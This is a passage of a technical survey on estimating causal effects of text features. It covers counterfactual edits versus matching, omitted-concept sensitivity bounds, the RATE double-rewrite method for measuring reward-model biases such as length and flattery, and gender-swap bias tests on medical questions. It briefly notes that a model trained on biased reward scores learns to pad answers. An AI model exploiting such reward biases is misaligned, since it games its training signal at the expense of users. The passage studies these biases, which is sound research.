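Abraham and colleagues compared several published methods, including *CausaLM*, with a crude matching baseline. To predict the classifier's output if the service in a review became good, the baseline picks a different real review whose four aspects have the desired values and uses the classifier's output for that review. The second review may describe another restaurant in another style. Yet the baseline performed best overall, and only two of the other methods equalled it on any of the distance measures.

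The comparison slightly favored the baseline, which received both the direction of each change and predicted labels for all four aspects. *CausaLM* received neither and can estimate only the effect of removing a concept. Still, a method meant to isolate a concept's effect should not do worse than a lookup among other people's reviews.

The reference effects also have a weakness, because the labellers checked only four aspects and many edits replaced a large part of the text. If a worker who made the waiter friendly also made the whole review sound less angry, no label would record the change in tone. The "true" effect of service would then be a + bδ, where U is tone.

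### Generated edits against matched reviews

A year later, language models could write the edits. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, asked ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and hold the confounding aspects fixed. They compared these edits with several kinds of matching, including a new one. For the new method, they trained a model to give similar representations to a review and its correct counterfactuals, and dissimilar ones to texts in which the wrong aspect had changed. The closest real review with the desired value then serves as the match. The table shows the average error across five classifiers and all three distances, with the human edits as the reference:

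| Method | One counterfactual or match | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the new representation | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on the four predicted aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Matching on the predicted probability of the desired value | 0.70 | 0.57 |

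Generated edits gave much better estimates than matching, although matching was up to 1,000 times faster. Averaging ten matches helped every method because many unrecorded differences between two reviews are accidental and average out. Averaging does not remove differences that regularly accompany the treated concept, so the bias bδ would remain even with ten thousand matches.

Gat and colleagues also prove a theorem about whether methods are order-faithful, meaning that they rank one concept above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. For any method that uses only observed data, they construct a second world that produces the same texts but contains a hidden confounder, which reverses the order of two effects. The method must give the same ranking in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. Counterfactual methods escape this result only because the proof assumes that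 the classifier's average output for the approximate counterfactuals equals its average output under the real intervention. Whether ChatGPT's edits satisfy this assumption is an empirical question that a four-label check can't settle.

Two of the same researchers later helped to overturn the main result. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object that human edits only approximate real interventions, and instead use texts generated by a process they specify completely. They write structural equations for at least eight concepts, such as a job applicant's education and work experience. GPT-4o then turns each set of values into a text of about 300 words, following a template and an invented persona. To produce a counterfactual, they change one concept, recalculate the concepts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o generate a new text with the same template and persona. The three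 datasets cover job applications, descriptions of medical symptoms, and interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work.

On these texts, the best matching method had an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.55 for edits by a language model. It also put concept changes in the right order more often, scoring 0.74 against 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This method finds matches with a model trained to predict the same label as the classifier. In the 2023 study, a similar method did no better than random matching when it used a single match.

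Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on the restaurant reviews because they are good at imitating how people edit short texts. The new datasets also differ from the reviews in that changing an applicant's education changes whatever the equations derive from it, as a real raise changes an applicant's savings. A language model that edits the text has no access to those equations, while the candidates for matching come from the same process and already reflect them. The two benchmarks therefore partly measure different things, and a method's success on one is little evidence of how it will do on the other.

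The new references are exact given the specified process, but that process includes GPT-4o, which may write in a different tone when the applicant is different. The benchmark counts any such change in tone as part of the concept's effect. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier responds to education or to tone would have to separate the two in another way.

### Finding the missing concepts

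A researcher can let a statistical model find the concepts instead of choosing them in advance. Fong and Grimmer did this in a 2016 experiment, which Imai and Nakamura reanalyse in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Fong and Grimmer asked 1,886 voters to rate up to four biographies each, chosen at random from 1,246 Wikipedia biographies of political candidates, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Their model found ten features, and candidates with a military background tended to get warmer ratings. But those candidates' biographies may also differ from the rest in length, in the candidate's education or in the details they include about the candidate's family.

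Grimmer (2017), in *Discovery of Treatments from High-Dimensional Interventions*, announced a proof that researchers can identify the effects of discovered features without randomising the features themselves. Such a proof needs assumptions about the features that the model does not find. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2021) sets out what a researcher must assume even when she assigns texts at random. In the notation above, every unmeasured feature must have either b = 0 or δ = 0, unless the errors happen to cancel. Discovering more features can reduce the number for which a researcher must assume this, but it doesn't tell her how many remain.

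In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) search for the feature of a text that has the largest effect on the outcome, rather than naming a concept in advance. Texts with the feature and texts without it must both be common. In their example, a lecturer wants a course description that attracts more students. She can restrict the search to style, since she cannot turn a statistics course into a chemistry course.

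This method suits the lecturer, who needs a better description more than an explanation. It is less useful for finding out what a network responds to. The feature is an unnamed score, so someone has to read high-scoring and low-scoring texts and decide what each group has in common. Texts that score high for "concrete" may also be shorter or friendlier. Because the method compares one mix of real texts with another, its estimate includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the feature.

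### How strong would a missing concept have to be?

A researcher who can't find the missing concepts can still ask how influential they would have to be to change her conclusion. This is a sensitivity analysis. Lin and colleagues adapt a general theory of omitted variables from Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, to the isolated effect of an attribute of a text. Their bound is

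|error| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

The researcher can estimate σ and ν from her data. Here, σ is the typical error when she predicts the outcome from the attribute and her summary of the rest of the text, and ν is the typical size of the weights that make texts with and without the attribute comparable. A text gets a large weight if its attribute is surprising given the rest. She has to choose the other two numbers, C_Y and C_D, which describe the missing language. C_Y is how much that language would improve the prediction of the outcome, and C_D is how much it would change the weights. C_Y and C_D correspond roughly to b and δ.

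The robustness value is the size of the estimate divided by σν. A missing concept can't reverse the estimate's sign as long as C_Y × C_D stays below this value. For example, if the estimate is 0.3 stars, σ is 0.5, and half of all texts have the attribute whatever else they contain, then ν is 2 and the robustness value is 0.3. If the rest of the text instead predicts the attribute with 99% certainty, ν is about 10 and the robustness value falls to 0.06, so a weak missing concept could reverse the sign.

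Lin and colleagues tried this on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, using a clinical trial's result as the reference answer. They compared many ways of summarising the posts. Nearly all the estimates had the right sign, but every 95% confidence interval included zero. Compressing two of the long numerical summaries to 200 numbers each moved their estimates from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it, even though compression discards information.

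To judge what values of C_Y and C_D are realistic, they removed recorded language, such as words about exercise, and measured how much explanatory power was lost. Even when they masked the drug names and all mentions of body weight, the loss was too small to have reversed the sign of the estimate. This is a sensible benchmark, but it assumes that unrecorded language matters no more than the language they removed. It also leaves out sampling error, which was already large enough here to put the sign in doubt.

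### A summary that gives the treatment away

A researcher can't avoid the problem by adjusting for everything in the text, as Gui and Veitch (2022) explain in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*. Suppose she wants to know whether polite emails get faster replies. She must compare polite and rude emails that are otherwise alike, but the full text of an email already determines whether it is polite. Given the text, the probability of politeness is 0 or 1, so no polite email has a rude counterpart with the same text. Adjusting for the full text is the extreme case of the trade-off between hidden confounders and overlap, because it leaves no overlap.

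Even an incomplete summary can cause this trouble. *The Confounder Trap* shows that representations learned from the full text can predict the treatment better than the real confounders would. It recommends masking the treatment's words before computing the representation, which improved overlap and reduced bias in its tests. Masking works best when a few identifiable words express the concept. It may not remove enough when the concept is a politician whom readers can recognise without the name.

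Gui and Veitch instead keep only the information that helps predict the outcome. They train a language model to predict how long the reply to each email would take if the email were polite, and how long if it were rude. These two numbers replace the text. Many polite and rude emails will have similar pairs of numbers, so the researcher can compare them.

This gives the right answer only if the text contains every common cause of politeness and reply time, and readers perceive the tone the writer intended. Some signs of politeness must also be unrelated to the confounders, so that discarding them leaves uncertainty about whether an email was polite. The two predictions are another weak point because, for a polite email, for example, the model has to predict the reply time of a rude version that nobody wrote.

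For a richer representation, Imai and Nakamura record the internal numbers of Llama 3, an open language model, while it writes the candidate biographies or repeats existing ones word for word. Since those numbers determine the text, they contain every confounder in it. They also determine whether the candidate has a military background, so adjusting for all of them would eliminate overlap.

A second network therefore compresses the numbers into a smaller summary. It is trained only to predict the voters' ratings, separately for candidates with and without a military background. After this training, Imai and Nakamura use the summary to estimate the probability that a biography mentions military service. They warn against training the summary to predict the treatment at the same time, because it would then retain everything that reveals the treatment. Gui and Veitch do include treatment prediction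 in training, but they adjust only for the two predicted outcomes.

In simulations based on the biographies, the new method had less bias than earlier ones, including Gui and Veitch's. On the real ratings, it estimated a significant effect of military experience on how voters rated a candidate. The data now include every confounder in the text, but the network might still fail to learn one from a limited number of ratings.

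The method also assumes what Imai and Nakamura call separability. The confounding features must not determine the treatment, and changing the treatment must not change those features. In practice, a researcher has to be able to imagine the same biography with and without military service. Estimated treatment probabilities close to 0 or 1 suggest that the confounding features do determine the treatment, but it is hard to test statistically whether changing the treatment would change them.

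Writers can evidently change the noise described in a restaurant review without changing the ambiance, even though a deafening room is part of what many people mean by a bad ambiance. Abraham and colleagues' data contain 1,145 pairs of reviews in which the noise label switches between negative and positive while the ambiance label stays the same. However, each label has only three values, so it could miss smaller changes in ambiance.

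## Reward models: cancelling unintended changes by rewriting twice

A language model that rewrites a text usually changes more than the instruction asks for. It corrects the spelling, tidies the layout and makes the tone slightly more formal. Nobody can list all these unintended changes, so in *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) try to cancel them without a list. They apply the idea to reward models.

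A reward model is a network that reads a question and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. They then train a language model to write answers that get high scores, so the reward model replaces human judges. Only differences between scores matter. In the usual Bradley–Terry form, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

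P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A lead of two points therefore corresponds to a probability of 88%.

Helpful answers are often long, so a reward model meant to reward helpfulness may have learnt to reward length. A language model trained on its scores would then learn to pad its answers. A developer therefore wants to know the average treatment effect of length, helpfulness or a cheerful tone on the score.

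### Three estimates of the same effect

Let R(y) be the score of answer y, and let W be 1 if the answer has the attribute, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't. Re(y, w) is what a language model returns when the researcher asks it to give y the value w and "change *nothing* else". There are three ways to estimate the effect:

| Estimate | Answers that have the attribute | Answers that lack it |
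|---|---|---|
| Naive | mean of R(y) | subtract mean of R(y) |
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| RATE | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

The naive estimate is the raw difference in score between two groups of answers, so it includes all the confounding. The other two estimates average the differences within each group, then weight the two averages by group size. These averages can differ for good reasons. For example, cutting a long answer may lower its score by more than expanding a short one raises it.

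In one of the paper's examples, the attribute is whether an answer starts with a vowel, which should not affect the score. The original answer starts with a vowel, contains typos and scores −7.6. The rewriter changes the opening and corrects the typos, which raises the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restores the vowel, and the score stays at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel greatly lowers the score. RATE compares the two corrected versions and gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

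The same thing happens with ordinary answers. One short answer from the internet forum ELI5, about the controls in first-person shooters, has no capital letters and scores 0.117 with a reward model called ArmoRM. GPT-4o's longer version scores 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortens that version again, the score is 0.147. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length is about 0.038 points, and the RATE estimate is about 0.007. Across the eight randomly chosen answers that the paper prints from this test, the single-rewrite estimate averages 0.019 and the RATE estimate averages 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to measure the effect of length, but they are enough to show that the choice of estimate matters.

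### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide the off-target properties of an answer into those that rewriting leaves alone (z), such as its topic and language, and those that it may change (v), such as spelling and layout. They then make two assumptions:

1. The changeable properties add to the score without interacting with anything else, so R = g(w, z) + h(v).
2. Every rewrite replaces v with a new random draw from the same distribution, whichever way the rewriter is changing the attribute.

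The true effect for one answer is g(1, z) − g(0, z). Write h̄ for the average of h over the rewriter's distribution. For an answer that has the attribute, the estimates are on average:

single rewrite: [g(1, z) + h(v)] − [g(0, z) + h̄] = true effect + h(v) − h̄
RATE: [g(1, z) + h̄] − [g(0, z) + h̄] = true effect

The rewriter's unintended changes appear in both texts that RATE compares, so their effects cancel in the difference. In the vowel example, h(v) − h̄ is −2.0, which is the effect of the typing errors.

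For an answer that lacks the attribute, the single-rewrite error is h̄ − h(v), which has the opposite sign to the error for an answer that has it. If half the answers have the attribute and both halves are equally untidy, the errors also cancel when the single-rewrite estimates are averaged over all answers. Rewriting twice is most useful when the groups differ in size or tidiness, or when the researcher wants the effect for only one group.

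### When they do not cancel

The second assumption fails if the rewriter behaves differently in the two directions. Suppose a reward model gives 0.01 points per word and nothing for helpfulness. Suppose also that the rewriter adds 50 words whenever it makes an answer more helpful, but leaves the length alone when it makes one less helpful. For answers of 100 words, the results are:

| Original | Score | After first rewrite | After second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE |
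|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unhelpful | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The true effect of helpfulness is zero, but both methods give 0.25 when there are equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful answers. For the helpful answers, RATE introduces an error that the single rewrite didn't have. If the rewriter also removed 50 words whenever it made an answer less helpful, RATE would give 0.5 for both groups.

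The paper's samples include such a change. GPT-4o made a positive answer negative by turning a list of what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" do into a list of what it is "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, and returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. The negative list was presumably also false. Since the second rewrite restored both the tone and the truth, RATE attributes the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment. Reber and colleagues also warn that safety training makes language models less likely to comply with requests to make an answer less helpful, so the two directions of rewriting can differ in this way too.

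The assumption also requires that v not depend on the text the rewriter starts from. For example, an answer might have four typing errors, each of which lowers the score by half a point, and the rewriter might correct half of the remaining errors each time. If the original has the attribute and the attribute has no effect, the original scores −2, the first rewrite −1 and the second −0.5. The true effect is zero, but the single-rewrite estimate is −1 and the RATE estimate is +0.5. RATE's error is smaller but has the opposite sign.

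To see how the first assumption can fail, suppose a reward model gives one point for a formal tone, but only if the spelling is correct. If every original contains misspellings, changing the tone alone would not change any score. But the rewriter also corrects the spelling, so its formal and informal versions differ by one point, and RATE reports an effect of 1. This is the effect of tone on the scores of well-spelled answers. A developer may even prefer to know that effect, since the language model she wants to train seldom misspells anything.

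Some attributes don't apply to every text. One answer in the data, which asks whether the user wants to fold clothes so that they are "always the same size", has no clear sentiment. After two rewrites, the phrase became "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples, revising the instructions and avoiding data to which the attribute doesn't apply. GPT-4o also rewrote the answers without seeing the questions, which matters little for length but could matter a lot for helpfulness.

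### Known effects and real reward models

To test RATE against a known answer, Reber and colleagues used a classifier of film reviews as the reward model. It scores how positive a review is, and they assumed that length has almost no effect on the score. From about 9,000 reviews, they built a series of datasets in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. The series ran from a dataset where half of the positive reviews were long to one where all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. The naive estimate of length's effect rose steadily across the series, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

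The last dataset has no overlap, so adjusting for sentiment would be impossible, but the rewriter can supply the missing reviews.

A second test measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores as the researchers increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The naive estimate rose again, while both rewriting methods gave fairly constant estimates, with RATE's the steadier. This is weaker evidence because nobody knows the true effect, and a rewriter that always lengthened answers when making them more helpful would also give a constant but wrong estimate. The film reviews provide a real check, but on an easy pair of attributes. GPT-4o can lengthen a review without making it more positive, but making an answer more helpful without lengthening it is much harder.

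Reber and colleagues then compared three public reward models. For the first, FsfairX, RATE gave a smaller estimate of the effect of length than the naive method did, because much of the apparent bias came from other properties that long answers tend to have. Earlier reports may therefore have exaggerated its length bias. The company NCSOFT built the second model to remove several biases from FsfairX. It removed the remaining length bias but also gave lower scores to complex answers. The third, ArmoRM, had little length bias and did not penalise complexity. The complexity result needs more caution than the length result, because a rewriter may well make an answer complex by using longer sentences or more words, and those changes would not cancel.

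### Rewriting one original in both directions

An alternative is to rewrite the same original twice, once to add the attribute and once to remove it, and compare the results. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) do this in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, and *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) uses a similar comparison to separate the effect of a rewrite's direction from the effect of rewriting itself. Because both texts have been rewritten once, both versions in the example of the four typing errors would have two errors left, and the estimate would correctly be zero. But the original already fits one of the two instructions, so the rewriter may change almost nothing, or it may make a long answer even longer. And if the rewriter adds information in only one of the two rewrites, this method fails just as RATE does.

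Wang and colleagues also use three rewriting models from different companies, because an effect common to all three is less likely to come from one model's tendencies. They say they cannot guarantee that this completely separates the intended change from unintended ones. Agreement among the three models also would not reveal a tendency they all share. Wang and colleagues also found that the average effect can depend heavily on the questions used. With the reward model Skywork-V2-8B, formatting an answer as a list raised the score by only 0.02 points across a broad mixture of questions, but by 2.30 points for questions about how to do everyday tasks.

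Rewriting once in each direction can provide a partial check. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to name behaviours that a reward model seems to favour. They test each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring of two answers and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If rewriting itself raises scores, adding a behaviour will seem to work even when the behaviour has no effect, but removing it will not. Requiring both tests to succeed therefore screens out this effect. For one version of their explainer, 65% of the proposed behaviours passed the first test, 59% passed the second and 48% passed both. The higher pass rate for adding is consistent with rewriting raising scores, though the two tests also start from different answers.

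A researcher can measure the off-target changes she suspects, whichever method she uses. If helpful rewrites average 150 words and unhelpful ones 100, length hasn't cancelled. For changes that are harder to count, she might ask another language model to compare the texts, but such judges miss some changes. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), four models judged passages in which a qualifier had changed, for example from "often" to "always". They were 23 to 60 percentage points more likely to approve the change when it was part of a broader rewrite. A checklist helped all four, although one still approved 19 of 80 altered passages. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to find out what influences language models that act as judges, allows for errors that its checks miss and requires only that accidental changes have small effects compared with the intended one.

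### Is length part of helpfulness?

In the example with 0.01 points per word, an estimate of 0.5 was wrong because the 50 extra words counted as an off-target change. Suppose instead that those words explain a step the user would not otherwise have understood. Someone could reasonably say that the explanation made the answer helpful and required the extra words. On that view, the effect of making the answer helpful is 0.5, and RATE is right. The texts and scores are the same under both descriptions, so no estimator can determine which is correct.

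Increasing helpfulness is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, like lowering total cholesterol. Reber and colleagues accept this and use the wording of the instruction to reduce the ambiguity. "Rewrite this response to be more helpful" doesn't specify how, while a longer version of the instruction specifies "additional relevant information or clarification". A developer who wanted to exclude the effect of length could ask for a more helpful answer with the same number of words. That would measure something definite, but the rewriter would have to cut other material, and the estimate would include the effect of those cuts.

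A reward model's proper behaviour is easier to define for a particular comparison than for scores in general. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) require only that length should not affect whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to an incorrect one. For school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and with a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was wordy. Length bias therefore still exists in current reward models, but it can now favour shorter answers.

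Only the wordy answers were rewrites, so this is a single-rewrite comparison. The same language model wrote all three, which should limit differences in style. But wordier answers may also contain repetition or irrelevant remarks, which could justify lower reward scores.

Another approach is to compare reward models' preferences with people's. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to make pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. People and models evaluated the same pairs, so the disagreement is real even if the rewriter made other changes, but its cause is less certain. In a published example of added length, "strengthens muscles" became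 "muscular fortification through resistance training", and the longer answer also recommended 30 minutes of exercise a day. The rewrite added jargon and information as well as words, and shortening it would probably remove all three.

### Training reward models on rewritten answers

Rewritten answers that reveal a bias might also help to remove it. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use them for this purpose in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, with a method called Crome. They divide an answer's properties into causal ones, such as accuracy and relevance, which determine its true quality, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which accompany quality but don't determine it. They therefore assume that length does not itself make an answer better. A language model identifies the causal properties, so the researchers do not need to list the spurious ones.

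Crome adds two kinds of pairs to the training data. In the first, a language model makes an answer better or worse in one causal property, and the label marks the better version. Since this may also change the length, the second kind presents two answers together with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. For example, two answers about exercise, one clearer and longer than the other, might appear under a question about tax. Neither is any use there, so the reward model should not give the longer one a higher score. For a tie with score difference d, training minimises

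−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

which is 0.69 when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points.

These ties cannot guarantee that the reward model will ignore length when the answers are relevant to the question. Suppose a model scores each answer by multiplying its relevance by its length. It would give both exercise answers zero under the tax question, which satisfies the tie, but it would still favour the longer one under a question about exercise. The paper's theoretical result does not provide this guarantee either. It assumes that changing a causal property leaves the spurious ones unchanged, but the paper acknowledges elsewhere that they often change together.

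Crome raised one model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models choose the better answer, from 81.2% with ordinary training to 87.8%. An earlier method that also adds artificial pairs reached 82.5%. Crome beat that method on 21 of 23 kinds of change that leave an answer's meaning intact, such as paraphrases and irrelevant comments. Versions with ties did better than a version without them. But part of the improvement may come from information about good answers already contained in the rewriting model. When a weaker model did the rewriting, Crome's lead over the earlier method fell from 5.3 points to 2.6.

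Training can also push a reward model too far. Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers people had rejected, added a feature such as jargon, and trained reward models to prefer the answers people had chosen. Disagreement with human judges fell by 17 percentage points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but by only 3 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured either of these last two features more than people did, so there was no excess preference to remove.

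The design of the pairs makes this kind of overcorrection likely. The chosen answer was already better before a list was added to the rejected one, so the label does not show whether the list made the rejected answer worse. A reward model can fit these pairs by recognising quality, by penalising lists, or both. This is less of a problem with Crome's first kind of pair, in which one answer is a rewrite of the other, because the two answers share most of their text.

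## Patient gender in medical questions: is the edit worse than a paraphrase?

Making an answer more helpful nearly always changes something else about it. Swapping "he" for "she" in a medical question seems much less likely to have side effects, since it changes only a word or two. Researchers who test language models for bias therefore rely on counterfactual pairs, two inputs meant to differ only in the target factor. They often report the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the model's answer changes.

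In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how often answers change when the gender stays the same. They took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, leaving out those in which gender matters clinically. A small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the gender words, and 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead.

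The 8-billion-parameter model changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase, a difference well within chance (p = 0.27). This looks more like sensitivity to any change in wording than gender bias, although the 14.9% alone would look like strong evidence of bias. A 70-billion-parameter model changed 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a difference that chance would explain less easily (p = 0.04).

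Yang and colleagues describe a gender swap as a treatment with several versions, like a change in total cholesterol, because a text can convey in many ways that a patient is female. Each version changes both the gender and the wording, and the paraphrase is meant to show the effect of changing the wording alone.

### A paraphrase of the same size

The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the edit. To check this, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 medical vignettes to different degrees, changing between 5% and 60% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama 3.1 8B answered whether each patient could manage at home, and 6% of its answers changed after the lightest paraphrases and 14% after the heaviest. A gender swap that alters 3% of the tokens would therefore look harmless next to a paraphrase that alters 40%, even if gender did matter.

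So they match each edit of each text with its own paraphrase. They calculate the share of tokens that the edit changes, then give GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. In one vignette, a 28-year-old woman's arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase changes "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

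This worked for 98% of the gender edits, but much less well for edits that rewrote most of a vignette. For one of those, the target was 222 token changes and the best paraphrase made only 142. When GPT-5.2 can't reach the target, Yang and colleagues use the closest paraphrase that doesn't exceed it. The baseline is then too small, if anything, which strengthens a finding that an edit doesn't exceed the baseline and weakens a finding that it does.

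### Measuring changes that flip nothing

The flip rate misses any change that leaves the most likely answer the same. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, nothing flips, whereas a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as a full flip. Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities themselves, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the model's probabilities for the possible answers before and after an edit, and M is the average of the two, then

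JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two sets of answers don't overlap. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 gives 0.021, and the fall from 0.52 to 0.48 gives 0.001.

Each text now has two divergences, one for the gender swap and one for the paraphrase. Their difference is

Δᵢ = JSD(originalᵢ, swappedᵢ) − JSD(originalᵢ, paraphrasedᵢ)

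Some questions are so finely balanced that almost any edit would change the answer, and subtracting within each text accounts for this. A paired t-test then shows whether the average difference is further above zero than chance would explain. A flip rate is a single number for the whole set, so it needs another method. Yang and colleagues draw a new set of texts at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate both flip rates. They repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the swap's rate is no higher than the paraphrase's.

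### The vignettes again, with a baseline

The main test case was *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of how models and people respond to the same edits. The researchers had a language model edit 100 medical vignettes in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases, and adding "colorful" language such as "wow" and "really". Four models and a group of medical students then answered three yes-or-no questions about each vignette: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed tests or other resources. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style influence models more than they influence people.

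They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answers to the original vignettes predict the answers to the edited ones. Higher values are supposed to mean steadier answers, but the measure also depends on how varied the answers are. If a model answers "yes" to the same 99 of 100 vignettes before and after an edit, and "no" to the other, its mutual information is only 0.06 even though no answers changed. People who answer "yes" half the time and change a tenth of their answers, equally in both directions, reach 0.37. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended tests, so their lack of variety may explain some of the gap between models and people.

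Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama models, comparing each edit with its matched paraphrase. They ran 120 tests, covering two models, four edits, three questions and five measures of change. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all of them for colourful language on the smaller model. No gender edit had a significantly larger effect than its paraphrase.

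A method that rarely finds an effect might be too strict. To check for this, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer for 87% of the vignettes and the larger one for 96%, far more than after a paraphrase. This question also serves as a manipulation check, a separate test of whether the edit changed how the model classifies the target factor, in this case gender. In the 13% of vignettes where the smaller model's answer stayed the same, the swap probably could not reveal much about the effect of gender.

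As a control, they repeated the test with an edit that should have no effect, making the patient a year older. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was just under the usual significance threshold (p = 0.046). One such result among several tests is not concerning.

### What sampling controls remove

Part of a flip rate may come from random sampling rather than the text. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

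They also show why this noise makes flip rates hard to interpret. Suppose a model recommends a scan with probability p₀ for a male patient and p₁ for the same patient described as female. Two runs on the same text differ with probability f = 2p(1 − p). One run on each text gives an expected flip rate of

½ (f₀ + f₁) + (p₁ − p₀)²

If p₀ is 0.6 and p₁ is 0.7, the expected flip rate is 0.45 + 0.01, or 46%. Rerunning the male version alone gives a flip rate of 48%. By this measure, the gender swap seems to make the model steadier, even though it makes a scan ten percentage points more likely.

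One remedy is to run each version many times, as with the film reviews. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to open-ended answers by comparing numerical summaries of their meaning. Another is to remove the randomness by always taking the most likely word. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, this worked for three of the four models they ran on their own machines, but a model hosted by an outside company still gave different answers to the same prompt.

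A third remedy, coupled sampling, uses the same random numbers for both versions. The sampler can choose each token by adding a separate random number to the logarithm of each candidate's probability and picking the candidate with the largest sum. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, reuse those random numbers after an edit. Setting the same random seed is not always enough because, for example, if the second run resumes partway through an answer, each random number applies to the wrong position.

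For the scan, coupling reduces the flip rate from 46% to 10%, and every remaining flip is towards a scan. The 10% is exactly the difference between the two probabilities, which coupling doesn't change. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) show the same effect in comparisons between models, where coupling left the average difference in accuracy unchanged but reduced the number of samples needed to measure it by up to 75%.

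None of these controls removes a model's sensitivity to wording. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island and ends up alone. They then renamed her Maeve and generated the story again with the same random numbers. It began in the same way, but the captain was reunited with a lost love. Random sampling can't explain the new ending, but it would be strange to conclude that the model associates the name Maeve with happiness in love.

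Yang and colleagues found the same limitation when they drew ten answers for each version of the medical vignettes. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers changed more than they would from resampling the original. Two of these were gender swaps on the larger model. Only two of the 14, both colourful-language edits on the smaller model, also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The two tests use different statistics, so sensitivity to wording may not account for all of the other 12.

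### Fifteen flips in one direction

Flip rates and divergences measure how much a model's answers change, but not in which direction. Suppose a model decides whether each of 100 patients should come to the clinic. Making the patients female changes 15 answers, all from "yes" to "no". Paraphrasing changes 14 answers, seven in each direction.

| | "Yes" to "no" | "No" to "yes" | Flip rate | Change in patients told to come in |
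|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient made female | 15 | 0 | 15% | −15 |
| Paraphrase | 7 | 7 | 14% | 0 |

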